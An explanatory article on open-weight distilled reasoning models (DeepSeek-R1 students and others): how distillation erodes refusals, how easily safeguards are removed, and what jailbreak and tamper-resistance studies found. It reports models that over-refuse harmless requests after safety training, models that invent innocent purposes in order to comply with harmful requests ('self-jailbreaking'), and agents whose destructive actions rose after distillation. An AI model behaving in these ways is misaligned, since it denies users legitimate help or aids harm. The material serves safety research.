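# Safety of openly released distilled reasoning models whose safeguards can be removed

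## Open weights, distillation and removable safeguards

A distilled reasoning model is a fairly small language model that learned to solve problems by imitating the written work of a larger one. Since early 2025, several companies have published such models as files that anyone can download, run and alter. Language models usually come with safeguards intended to stop them from helping with serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. The developer controls these safeguards while the model runs on its servers, but anyone who runs a downloaded copy controls that copy's safeguards and can remove many of them.

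The danger of openly releasing a distilled reasoning model depends partly on how hard its safeguards are to remove and what it can do without them. It also depends on whether the model helps people do things they could not have done with search engines, textbooks or other models.

### Weights

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights are the numbers inside that function, usually billions of them. During training, the developer runs the model on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts to improve the output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad knowledge. Post-training comes next and costs much less. Developers show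 the model good answers to copy (supervised fine-tuning), or let it make attempts and reward the good ones (reinforcement learning).

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call these models "open source", but this is usually inaccurate because most developers don't release their training data and code, and some attach licence conditions, as Meta does with its Llama models. The distinction matters little for misuse, because a person can change a model's behaviour with the weights alone. A company can instead keep the weights private and let customers send requests through a website or a programming interface (an API).

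### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it drowns. An ordinary model answered "sugar cube" and then reinterpreted the clues to fit. A reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checked each against the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. Generating the extra text takes computing power every time someone uses the model. It helps most in mathematics, programming and science, where hard problems can be split into smaller steps.

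OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in 2024 but hid its chains of thought. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) describes as the first highly capable reasoning model to show its reasoning to users. This visible reasoning made R1 convenient to imitate.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. For reasoning models it goes roughly like this:

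1. The developer collects problems, many of them in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answer.
2. The teacher writes out worked answers, with all the intermediate steps.
3. The developer discards the bad ones. Generating many answers and keeping only those that pass a check has a name, rejection sampling.
4. The developer fine-tunes the student on what remains, adjusting its weights until it tends to produce the teacher's text when given the same problem.

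Distillation takes few resources because the student does not have to discover anything by trial and error. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 teacher-written examples. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot by itself improve on the best models, but it can spread their abilities quickly, even when the teacher's weights are secret.

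The best-known case is the six students that DeepSeek (2025) released alongside R1 on 20 January 2025. Marjanović and colleagues reconstruct how the teacher was trained. DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3. The result reasoned well but wrote unreadably and switched between languages. DeepSeek then made a better intermediate model using cleaned-up worked answers and more reinforcement learning, and used it to generate about 600,000 heavily filtered examples of reasoning. Another 200,000 examples covered other kinds of request. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same proportions, about three quarters reasoning and one quarter general. DeepSeek went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on all 800,000 examples, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that included safety training.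 *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) reports that the safety training relied on a separate scoring model, trained on 106,000 prompts labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

The students went through almost none of this. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning existing models on about 800,000 samples. Its model card lists four Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two Llama models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. According to a summary by the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, the reasoning samples came from R1 and the rest from DeepSeek-V3, and the students received only supervised fine-tuning. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no documented safety training for the students.

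DeepSeek assembled the 800,000 examples before the teacher's safety stage. If the students were trained on that same set, as the matching size and make-up suggest, they learned to imitate a version of the teacher that had not yet gone through that stage. They could still have acquired some tendency to refuse harmful requests, either from the general samples or from the models they were built on, though only testing can show how much. The 70-billion-parameter student was built on a Llama model that Meta had already trained as an assistant, while the other five were built on models without that training.

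None of this is inevitable in a small open-weight model. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as another student model trained without the reinforcement learning its teacher received. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b went through both reinforcement learning and explicit safety training that taught it to reason about written safety rules.

Distillation transferred ability very well. On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, DeepSeek reports 79.8% for the teacher, 72.6% for the 32-billion-parameter student and 28.9% for the smallest student, against 9.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the smallest student scored only 33.8% and GPT-4o 49.9%. Imitation seems to pass on a way of working more readily than factual knowledge, which matters for any misuse that depends on specialist knowledge. The comparison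 is a little unfair, since the smallest student started from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on small models and got worse results than with distillation.

The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) covers several groups that collected mathematics and coding problems with validated chains of thought from R1, then trained small models on them. DeepSeek's licence expressly permits training on R1's outputs. A distilled model may therefore come from a group with no safety staff, and the teacher model's developer has no say in which safeguards it gets.

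### Three kinds of safeguard

Much of the protection on closed models comes from external safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers, monitors that look for patterns of abuse, and account controls that let a company ban a customer. Someone running an open-weight model can choose not to run these safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes them as trivial to disable, but still useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and for businesses that want a filter in their own product.

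Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Its effects are stored in the weights, so they are included in the download, but anyone who has the weights can train them further. The institute's researchers say that people can undo current refusal training quickly and cheaply. Refusals can also weaken without malicious intent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data had this effect. Distillation is a form of fine-tuning, so it could also erode any refusal training the student model started with.

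Data filtering is the earliest safeguard. The developer removes hazardous material before pre-training, so the model never learns it and later users cannot unlock it. In joint work with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the UK institute found that filtering could be over ten times more effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites one test in which filtering did little for OpenAI's gpt-oss. It concludes that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. A filtered model can also still use dangerous information supplied in a document.

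| Safeguard | Where it sits | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| External safeguards | Software around the model | Lost, unless the new user chooses to run them |
| Refusal training | The weights | Remains, but others can undo it cheaply |
| Data filtering | What the weights never learned | Lasts longest, though new training or outside documents can fill the gap |

A safeguard's tamper resistance is the effort needed to undo it by changing the model's weights. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal burdensome.

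Developers who distill into an existing model largely cannot use the most durable of these measures, filtering the pre-training data. Alibaba and Meta had already chosen the pre-training data for Qwen and Llama before DeepSeek used those models as students. DeepSeek could filter its own 800,000 samples, but that could not remove what the student models had already learned.

### Why nobody can recall a release

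In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month. If a similar fault were found in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it could not make anyone install it or delete the copies already on other people's machines.

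Bengio and colleagues think that removing a model from hosting sites such as Hugging Face is still a significant barrier to casual misusers, though a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. The developer also can no longer see what users do with the model, so it may get no warning that a correction is needed.

Someone only has to remove a model's safeguards once. Tse and colleagues observe that a skilled team can do this and publish the altered model, which people without that skill can then download. A safeguard that stops most users may therefore protect very little if it does not also stop the few who would share an altered version.

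### Why size matters

To run at a reasonable speed, a model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, which is common for home use, a 7-billion-parameter student needs about 3.5 gigabytes and a 32-billion-parameter one about 16. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory. The 671-billion-parameter teacher needs about 336 gigabytes at the same compression. It uses only 37 billion parameters for any given word, which reduces computation but not memory use, because all the parameters must be in memory. A copy of the model card on Dell's website lists only data-centre servers as suitable for the teacher. In July 2026 the investor Tomasz Tunguz put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, or about 1,400 gigabytes at the same compression.

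Anyone can legally use the largest open-weight models, which Epoch AI placed about four months behind closed ones in 2026, but few can do so in practice. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of these models is mainly a concern with well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. Renting servers lowers that barrier, but it involves a company that might notice the misuse.

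Small distilled models can run on consumer hardware. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best available six to twelve months earlier. Its comparison included two of DeepSeek's distilled models. Epoch adds that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the true lag may be somewhat longer.

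### What open weights are good for

People want open-weight models for the same features that make them hard to control. Some safety research, especially on a model's internal workings, requires access to the weights, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims, look for flaws, or simulate attacks under realistic conditions. However, nobody can reproduce the training from start to finish without the training data and code.

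Privacy is a more everyday benefit. A hospital or law firm can run a model on its own machines without sending records to another company. Local models also work where the internet connection is poor.

Bengio and colleagues note that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Open weights also let people without that money adapt a leading model to a minority language or to a task such as medical note-taking. A distilled model is often the practical choice for these users because it runs on hardware they already own, which is also why it worries safety researchers.

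The political argument for open weights is that a few firms in a few countries should not decide alone what AI does and who may use it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) list the distribution of decision-making power among the main benefits of openness, along with innovation, competition and transparency. Tse and colleagues make a similar case and add that people defending against cyberattacks benefit from models they can adapt and run themselves. Z.AI, which helped develop their framework, publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in promoting openness. But the UK institute, which has no products to sell, also describes such models as the lifeblood of open research and innovation.

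### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a task that comes from having the model:

Uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

Suppose 5% of novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine alone, and 12% do so with a search engine and a model. The model's uplift is 7 percentage points. It is equally true that the model more than doubled their chances, but this sounds worse, so it helps to know both percentages. Uplift also depends on the person. An expert who would succeed anyway gains almost nothing, and a novice who follows bad advice from the model can do worse than without it.

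An uplift trial in which the model declines half the questions measures the effect of its safeguards as well as its knowledge. If people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards after release, the relevant figure is the uplift from the model without them. A worst-case evaluation provides part of that answer by testing what the model can do, assuming its safeguards are gone, but it doesn't measure how much the model helps people.

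Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, search engines and books already allow. In the example, if a model that anyone can already download raises novices' chance of success to 11%, the new release adds one percentage point, not seven. Estimating the level of risk from that figure also requires estimates of how many people would try, how much harm a success would do, and how well society's defences would cope. Kapoor and colleagues built a framework for this kind of assessment and found in 2024 that existing research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also thought that some of the disagreement about these risks arose because studies examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

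A known weakness of the measure is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Five releases that each add one point will together add five, although every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. Bengio and colleagues warn about this accumulation.

A distilled student model can add risk even when it is weaker than a teacher whose weights are already public, because it runs on a gaming graphics card while the teacher needs a server. Comparing their test scores would put the student's marginal risk at zero, since it adds no new ability. For someone who could never have run the teacher privately, the relevant comparison is between the student and other models that fit on their own machine.

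## Benchmark tests of distilled reasoning models as released

Several groups have sent harmful requests to DeepSeek's distilled R1 models, which had no documented safety training, and counted how often the models complied. Most complied more often than ordinary assistants of the same family and size, but the gap varied a lot between tests, and on some tests the distilled models complied less often.

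### How a safety benchmark works

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of harmful requests and a way of marking the answers. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) used StrongREJECT, which has 313 requests on subjects such as hate, illegal goods and non-violent crime. The tester sends each request to the model, and a judge decides whether the answer is harmful. The judge is usually another language model, because marking thousands of answers by hand is slow. Papers report either the share of safe answers or the share of harmful ones. They often call the harmful share an "attack success rate", even when nobody has tried to trick the model. Many papers also test jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's refusals.

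Models used as judges make mistakes. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's verdicts with people's on a sample of 300 answers and found a 4.6% discrepancy, with GPT-4o judging more harshly. An error of that size hardly matters when one model gives harmful answers 60% of the time and another 5%, but it could easily hide a difference of two percentage points.

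Benchmark results depend on how answers are scored. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) scored the severity of each StrongREJECT answer from 0 to 1, and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model averaged 0.44. Yong and Bach used the same benchmark but counted an answer as harmful if it passed a low threshold on a five-point scale. They found harmful-answer rates of 60% to 95% for reasoning models, including the DeepSeek model. The two results can both be right, because the first is an average severity and the second is the share of answers past a threshold.

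Some answers comply with a request but are useless. In the multilingual study by Zhang and colleagues, further training made a Llama model give fewer safe answers, but most of the answers that were no longer safe were "invalid" rather than unsafe. Anyone who saw only the safe-answer rate would have thought the model had become more dangerous.

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score, so careful testers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest, a common test for this, includes 250 harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* that DeepSeek's distilled 70-billion-parameter model, when asked about Harry Potter's criminal history, replied that it had no access to internal company information.

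### Safety before and after distillation

In February 2025, Zhou and colleagues tested R1 and the largest model distilled from it. For comparison, they also tested Llama 3.3 (which DeepSeek had trained to make that distilled model), DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's closed model o3-mini. The tests covered 5,694 requests that broke company policies or government rules, 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, 500 attempts to misuse a tool that runs code, and 200 simulated conversations in which the model had to trick someone into giving up information. They used GPT-4o to judge the results.

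| Safe answers (%) | Llama 3.3 | 70B student | R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and legal violations | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 | 70.1 |
| Cyberattack requests | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 | 80.9 |
| Misuse of a code tool | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 | 95.4 |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |

The student did worse than Llama 3.3 on all four, but Llama 3.3 was already hardly safe, and only the code-tool result shows a large loss. The student gave harmful answers to fewer jailbreak requests than Llama (75% against 82%) and did 11 points better on hateful content. Zhou and colleagues overstate their results when they write that distillation lowered safety in all their tests.

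Counting harmful answers doesn't measure how helpful those answers are. When Llama 3.3 and the distilled model both answered a harmful request, automated scoring models usually rated the distilled model's answer as more helpful. In the phishing conversations, the distilled model scored 1.96 out of 5 for manipulation skill, compared with 1.61 for Llama.

The distilled model's written reasoning was less safe than its final answers. On the code-tool test, 43% of its answers were safe but only 35% of its reasoning was, and on jailbreak requests the figures were 29% and 15%. R1 showed the same pattern. In one case, its reasoning contained a list of ways to break into a computer network, followed by a statement that this was illegal, and its final answer was a polite refusal. Anyone running an open-weight model can read the reasoning, so refusing in the final answer does little to keep harmful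 information from them.

A month later, a team at the telecoms company China Unicom tested all six students in Chinese. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared each with an assistant from the same family. On average, the students were slightly worse at identifying risky content in multiple-choice questions (74.0% against 76.2%) and refused slightly fewer risky questions (59.4% against 60.7%), but they gave harmful answers less often (3.1% against 5.6%). More than half of that improvement came from the smallest model.

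On the multiple-choice questions, the two lowest-scoring assistants did worse than their distilled counterparts, and the other four did better than theirs. The largest drop was in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 91.6% to 81.9%. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen assistants gave no harmful answers, while their distilled counterparts gave them about 1% of the time. Recognition of discriminatory content got worse in all six models. Training on the same 800,000 examples seems to have pulled the six towards a similar, middling level of safety. The team suggests that the weaker models may have learned something useful from the Chinese-language material in those examples.

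Of the six students, only the 70-billion-parameter one allows a direct comparison before and after distillation. The other five started from base models without assistant training, but the China Unicom team compared them with finished assistants that Alibaba and Meta had made from the same bases. The results for these five show how DeepSeek's students differ from the assistants a user might have chosen instead, but they don't isolate the effect of distillation.

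The largest study so far, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), tested 32 open-weight models from 13 families on five benchmarks, with and without manipulation. An automated judge rated each answer nine times, and the majority verdict counted. DeepSeek's distilled models were among the three least safe families, and Li and colleagues concluded that simple distillation causes a systematic loss of safety. Their most striking result, a rise in harmful answers from 7.9% to 58.6% after DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, comes from requests with manipulative wording added, so it doesn't describe ordinary use. Li and colleagues also name Llama 3.1 as the starting model, while the two 2025 studies name Llama 3.3. Under the same manipulation, two other distilled models resisted better than the models they were compared with, and three barely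 improved. A loss of safety is therefore clearly common, but "systematic" seems too strong.

Distilled models also do worse on some other safety measures and better on others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares them with ordinary assistants and reports that toxic answers to harmless prompts rose only from 17.7% to 20.3%, while stereotyping more than doubled, from 4.9% to 10.5%. Leaks of private information in the hardest privacy test fell from 96.5% to 49.7%.

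### Why refusals weaken

The simplest explanation is that distillation changes the weights that hold the student model's refusal training, and a set of mathematics problems does nothing to preserve its refusals.

Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Slow Tuning and Low-Entropy Masking for Safe Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, tested a way to keep distillation from making models less safe. They first distilled GPT-3.5's worked answers into three very small models, and safe answers from the smallest Qwen2.5 model they used fell from 55% to 16%. They then repeated the distillation, but scaled back the change to the weights after each pass through the data and skipped words the model could already predict easily. With these changes, 69% of its answers were safe. Compared with ordinary distillation, average reasoning accuracy fell only from 54.6% to 52.9%, but accuracy on the type of puzzle used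 in training fell from 65% to 36%. If distillation overwrites refusals, smaller changes to the weights should preserve more of them, and they did. The safety test had only 80 requests, so the safety percentages are rough.

Harmless general-purpose data can have the same effect. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used ordinary instructions to distill larger assistants into smaller ones from the same families. Harmful answers rose from 12% to 40% for a Llama student on one benchmark, and from 16% to 51% for a Gemma student on another. How much safety declined depended greatly on the layout of the training examples. Budathoki and colleagues attribute this mainly to the student's layout, but their worst results appeared only when student and teacher shared a layout, so the teacher's layout may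 matter more than they suggest.

Five of DeepSeek's distilled models started from base models that had little refusal training to lose, so overwriting alone can't explain the group's results. Missing safety training is a more natural explanation for those five.

Alternatively, the student may learn unsafe patterns from the teacher's reasoning. The teacher, R1, had safety weaknesses of its own. Marjanović and colleagues found some evidence that it was substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, although Zhou and colleagues found it safer than V3 on broad policy violations and worse on cybersecurity. DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. It rated R1 as safer with external risk controls running, but a download doesn't include those controls.

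The best evidence about the reasoning of the teacher model, R1, comes from an attempt to make its students safer. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, collected R1's responses to harmful requests, kept only those that an automated filter marked as safe, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter student on 1,000 of them. The rate of harmful answers fell from 60% to 20% on plain requests, but only from 66% to 54% under a strong automated jailbreak.

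To find out why, the team read the supposedly safe responses and identified five risky patterns:

- The reasoning never recognises that the request is harmful.
- It wavers over whether to grant the harmful request.
- It rejects the harmful request but wavers over the packaging, such as whether to play a character that the user has asked for.
- It adds harmful details along the way.
- It reaches one conclusion, and the final answer does the opposite.

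The filter removed most of these, but it kept responses that wavered over the packaging because nothing in them was harmful in itself, so their share doubled from 33% to 66%. The team then tested whether this pattern caused the harmful answers. Removing the other four made no difference, while removing all five cut the harmful-answer rate from 45% to 21%. A student model can apparently learn to hesitate from examples that all end in a refusal.

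The multilingual study by Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained three small models on about 28,000 responses from OpenAI's o1-mini, which gave harmful answers to 3.1% of the test requests. Training on this safer teacher's responses raised the harmful-answer rate from 5.0% to 21.6% for a small Gemma model and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B. The rise for Llama was too small to distinguish from chance. About a third of the teacher's responses were borderline, such as careful discussions of a sensitive subject. When the researchers removed these, the increases shrank or reversed.

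A student model can also pick up its teacher model's attitudes from answers that have nothing to do with safety. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of a teacher to accept risks to people for a business goal and another to avoid them. Both versions answered the same science and mathematics questions, and students were trained only on the correct answers. The students were then tested on workplace decisions that involved a risk of harm. A Qwen student chose the safer option 31% of the time after learning from the risk-accepting teacher and 59% after learning from the cautious one. About 2% of the words accounted for much of the effect, and most were ordinary words that no human reviewer would flag. Later safety training made the students more cautious, but students of the risk-accepting teacher still differed from those of the unmodified teacher. *Subliminal Transfer of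 Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for models that carry out tasks on a computer. In one setting, destructive actions rose by 34 points even though the training data had been filtered.

But Tang and Yen found no consistent change in how often student models refused harmful requests, and a second teacher family produced weaker effects. Their result is a good reason to consider which teacher model was used, but it doesn't explain the lack of refusals.

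Yong and Bach propose a third explanation, which they call self-jailbreaking. They tested nine reasoning models, including two of DeepSeek's distilled models, with plain harmful requests. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning versions did so 60% to 95% of the time. In many cases, the model first noted in its reasoning that the request was illegal, then supplied an innocent purpose that the user had never mentioned. When asked how to steal customers' card details, one model suggested that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, then helped.

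Simple forgetting seems unlikely to explain this, because the models could still label the requests as unsafe with 95% to 99% accuracy when asked to. Direct copying also seems unlikely, because the researchers found none of the usual excuses in the 1,000 examples used to train one of the models. To test cause and effect, they stopped that model at an excuse, made it rewrite the sentence without one, and measured its internal activity. The excuses pushed the model towards compliance and away from treating the request as harmful, while the rewritten sentences had almost no effect.

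Such excuses appeared in only 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, so something else caused the rest. Yong and Bach also found that reasoning training had made the model more compliant in general, before it wrote any excuses. This fits well with overwriting, in which training weakens the model's tendency to refuse but preserves its knowledge of what is harmful, and the extra reasoning lets it produce excuses that overcome the remaining tendency. The teacher's risky habits seem to matter most when developers use its answers as safety training examples. Those habits can't be necessary for the original loss of safety, which also occurs when the training data contains only harmless problems.

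### Repairing the students

Safety training makes distilled models safer, as we would expect if they are unsafe mainly because they were never trained to refuse. The difficulty is doing this without making them refuse too much.

For *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang and colleagues asked R1 to reason about 15,000 harmful requests and refuse them, then fine-tuned DeepSeek's students on the results. The 32-billion-parameter student's score on plain StrongREJECT requests fell from 0.25 to 0.00. Under two kinds of jailbreak, it fell from 0.73 to 0.27 and from 0.61 to 0.10. Average performance on reasoning and truthfulness tests stayed about the same. The paper describes the increase in refusals of harmless requests as slight, but its own figures for the smaller students are dreadful:

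| Student size (parameters) | Harmful requests refused outright: before → after | Harmless requests answered in full: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.5% → 85.5% | 78.4% → 18.4% |
| 7 billion | 35.5% → 98.0% | 90.0% → 9.6% |
| 8 billion | 24.5% → 87.0% | 90.8% → 56.8% |
| 14 billion | 24.5% → 87.0% | 94.0% → 74.8% |
| 32 billion | 26.5% → 81.0% | 94.0% → 79.2% |

The repaired 7-billion-parameter model answers fewer than one in ten of these harmless requests in full. The requests are chosen to sound alarming, so the model would fully answer a larger share of everyday requests, but few people would keep it if they could download the original. Small distilled models also run on more ordinary hardware than larger ones.

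The 15,000 examples were all harmful requests, which probably explains the problem. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang and colleagues used the same instructions to generate refusals but trained on only 1,000 of them, mixed with 100 harmless requests and helpful answers. The 7-billion-parameter student refused 5.3% of harmless requests. Without the harmless examples, some of their safety-trained models refused up to 54.7%. The 100 harmless examples came from the same collection as the test questions, so this comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of adding them.

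The team also rewrote the instructions to discourage wavering. Across four models, the average rate of harmful answers under the strong jailbreak fell from 63% to 13%. Short reasoning worked about as well as long reasoning, but some reasoning was necessary. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter student to give a stock refusal with no reasoning, its average harmful-answer rate stayed at 63%.

Very little safety data may be enough to make a model refuse harmful requests if it is included during reasoning training rather than added later. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safety reasoning to the 1,000 science and puzzle examples used to train one model, and it then refused over 95% of harmful requests without losing reasoning ability. Excuses for complying still appeared in 37% of its safe responses, but the model refused anyway. Adding 50 examples takes little effort, so the weak refusals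 of many distilled models look more like an oversight than an unavoidable result of improving reasoning.

Other repairs have had more mixed results. The China Unicom team used about 50,000 examples, some for safety and some for reasoning, and cut its students' average harmful-answer rate from 3.1% to 1.6%. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares two earlier methods and finds that one gave little protection, while the other often made models refuse harmless requests. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that training on another model's safe answers can improve safety but consistently damages reasoning, and proposes using the student's own answers instead. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds that students that learn safety reasoning from a teacher remain less safe than the teacher,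 partly because the base model's behaviors resurface.

High safety scores on direct requests can also be misleading. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two repaired versions of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model handled every direct harmful request safely, but were less reliable when they had to infer a harmful aim spread across a long document.

### Newer students

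DeepSeek's first students are almost two years old, and some later ones refuse plain requests much more reliably. In tests by Zhang, Loye and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, from the same generation as the Qwen3-8B student, gave harmful answers to 4% of plain requests, compared with 36% to 60% for the three DeepSeek students. Jailbreaks removed this advantage, raising Qwen3-14B's rate to 84% under one and 92% under another. Better safety training reduced these rates to 2% and 18%.

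Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on and off. On one benchmark, 11.5% of its final answers were harmful with reasoning and 8.8% without, which fits the idea that reasoning can undermine a refusal. They also tested a later distilled model from DeepSeek, built on Qwen3-8B. It gave harmful responses to manipulatively worded prompts 9% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-8B. Under a stronger manipulation, both models did so about 37% of the time. Distillation doesn't seem to have made this model less safe overall. The safest models in the study were OpenAI's gpt-oss models and a large Qwen reasoning model, so an open-weight model can reason well and still refuse reliably.

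### Willingness and ability

A harmful-answer rate measures how often a model tries to help with harmful requests, but the judge usually cannot check whether the help would work. A weak model can look safe on this measure. BLOOM-1.1B, the oldest of the three small models that Ma and colleagues tested, averaged about 2% on reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 71% of harmful requests. After ordinary distillation, its reasoning average rose to 30% and its safe answers fell to 45%. Some of that fall may have occurred simply because the model had become able to answer questions at all.

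The rates also apply only to the weights the researchers tested. The *RealSafe-R1* safety training raised the 32-billion-parameter student's outright refusals of harmful requests on XSTest from 26.5% to 81.0%, but the model's score on graduate-level science questions stayed at 61.45%. The training changed which requests the model refused but left its scientific ability intact, so anyone who undoes the refusals can still use that ability.

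## Experiments on whether safeguards survive changes to the weights

Safety training can make a distilled model refuse harmful requests, but the UK AI Security Institute warns that people can undo such safeguards quickly and cheaply. In February 2025, the research organisation FAR.AI found this to be true of one of the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

Harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals, and it also weakens defences designed to be tougher. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several protected models on harmless general text, and the protections they had added after pretraining quickly stopped working.

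Most of the useful research is therefore about defences that might make removal expensive.

### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but leaves most of what the model learned during pretraining intact, so a model that refuses to explain how a toxin works may still be able to. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues, who describe the effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain. A little further training on a related task brings those abilities back. This fits the *RealSafe-R1* result, in which a distilled model learned to refuse far more often while its science score didn't change.

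Removing a model's refusals achieves little if it never learned the harmful material. EleutherAI's summary of its research, *Deep Ignorance*, gives the example that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help, even if it never refuses. Someone would have to teach it the subject, which requires the teaching material as well as a computer.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to provide some of this benefit for a model that has already learned the material. The best-known method is circuit breaking, in which the developer trains small additions to the network using harmful and harmless examples. The additions push the model's internal activity on harmful examples in directions unrelated to the original ones, which scrambles its processing of the topic, but they should leave its activity on harmless examples unchanged. In latent adversarial training, the developer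 disturbs the model's internal activity in ways chosen to provoke the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway.

These methods have not held up well. The UK institute says people can undo current ones in minutes with a few dozen training examples. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that existing techniques consistently failed within several hundred training steps, often sooner. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.) They left one well-known method out of their own experiments, partly because other researchers had found that it failed to resist further training and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

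### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance*, the UK institute's joint study with EleutherAI and Oxford, tested whether data filtering lasts longer. Researchers can't answer this by studying a finished commercial model, because they don't know what it would have learned from unfiltered data. So O'Brien and colleagues trained their own 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the data and the defences.

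They filtered the pretraining data to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. They first searched every document for terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. The strictest filter removed the rest. A less strict version passed some of these documents to a small language model trained on expert-labelled examples to distinguish worrying documents from ordinary biology. This version then restored the documents classified as ordinary. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

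The researchers measured the result with a public multiple-choice test of "proxy" knowledge, meaning harmless facts that are close to the dangerous ones. The test is easy to game, because always picking the longest of the four options scores 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. The researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options together and has to judge separately how likely each one is.

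Before anyone tampered with the weights, filtering and circuit breaking looked about equally effective. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice version and filtering on the harder version, where the filtered models scored about as well as chance. Neither method did much harm to general knowledge, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension. A developer who tested only the finished model would have had little reason to choose filtering, which is more expensive and has to be decided on before pretraining starts.

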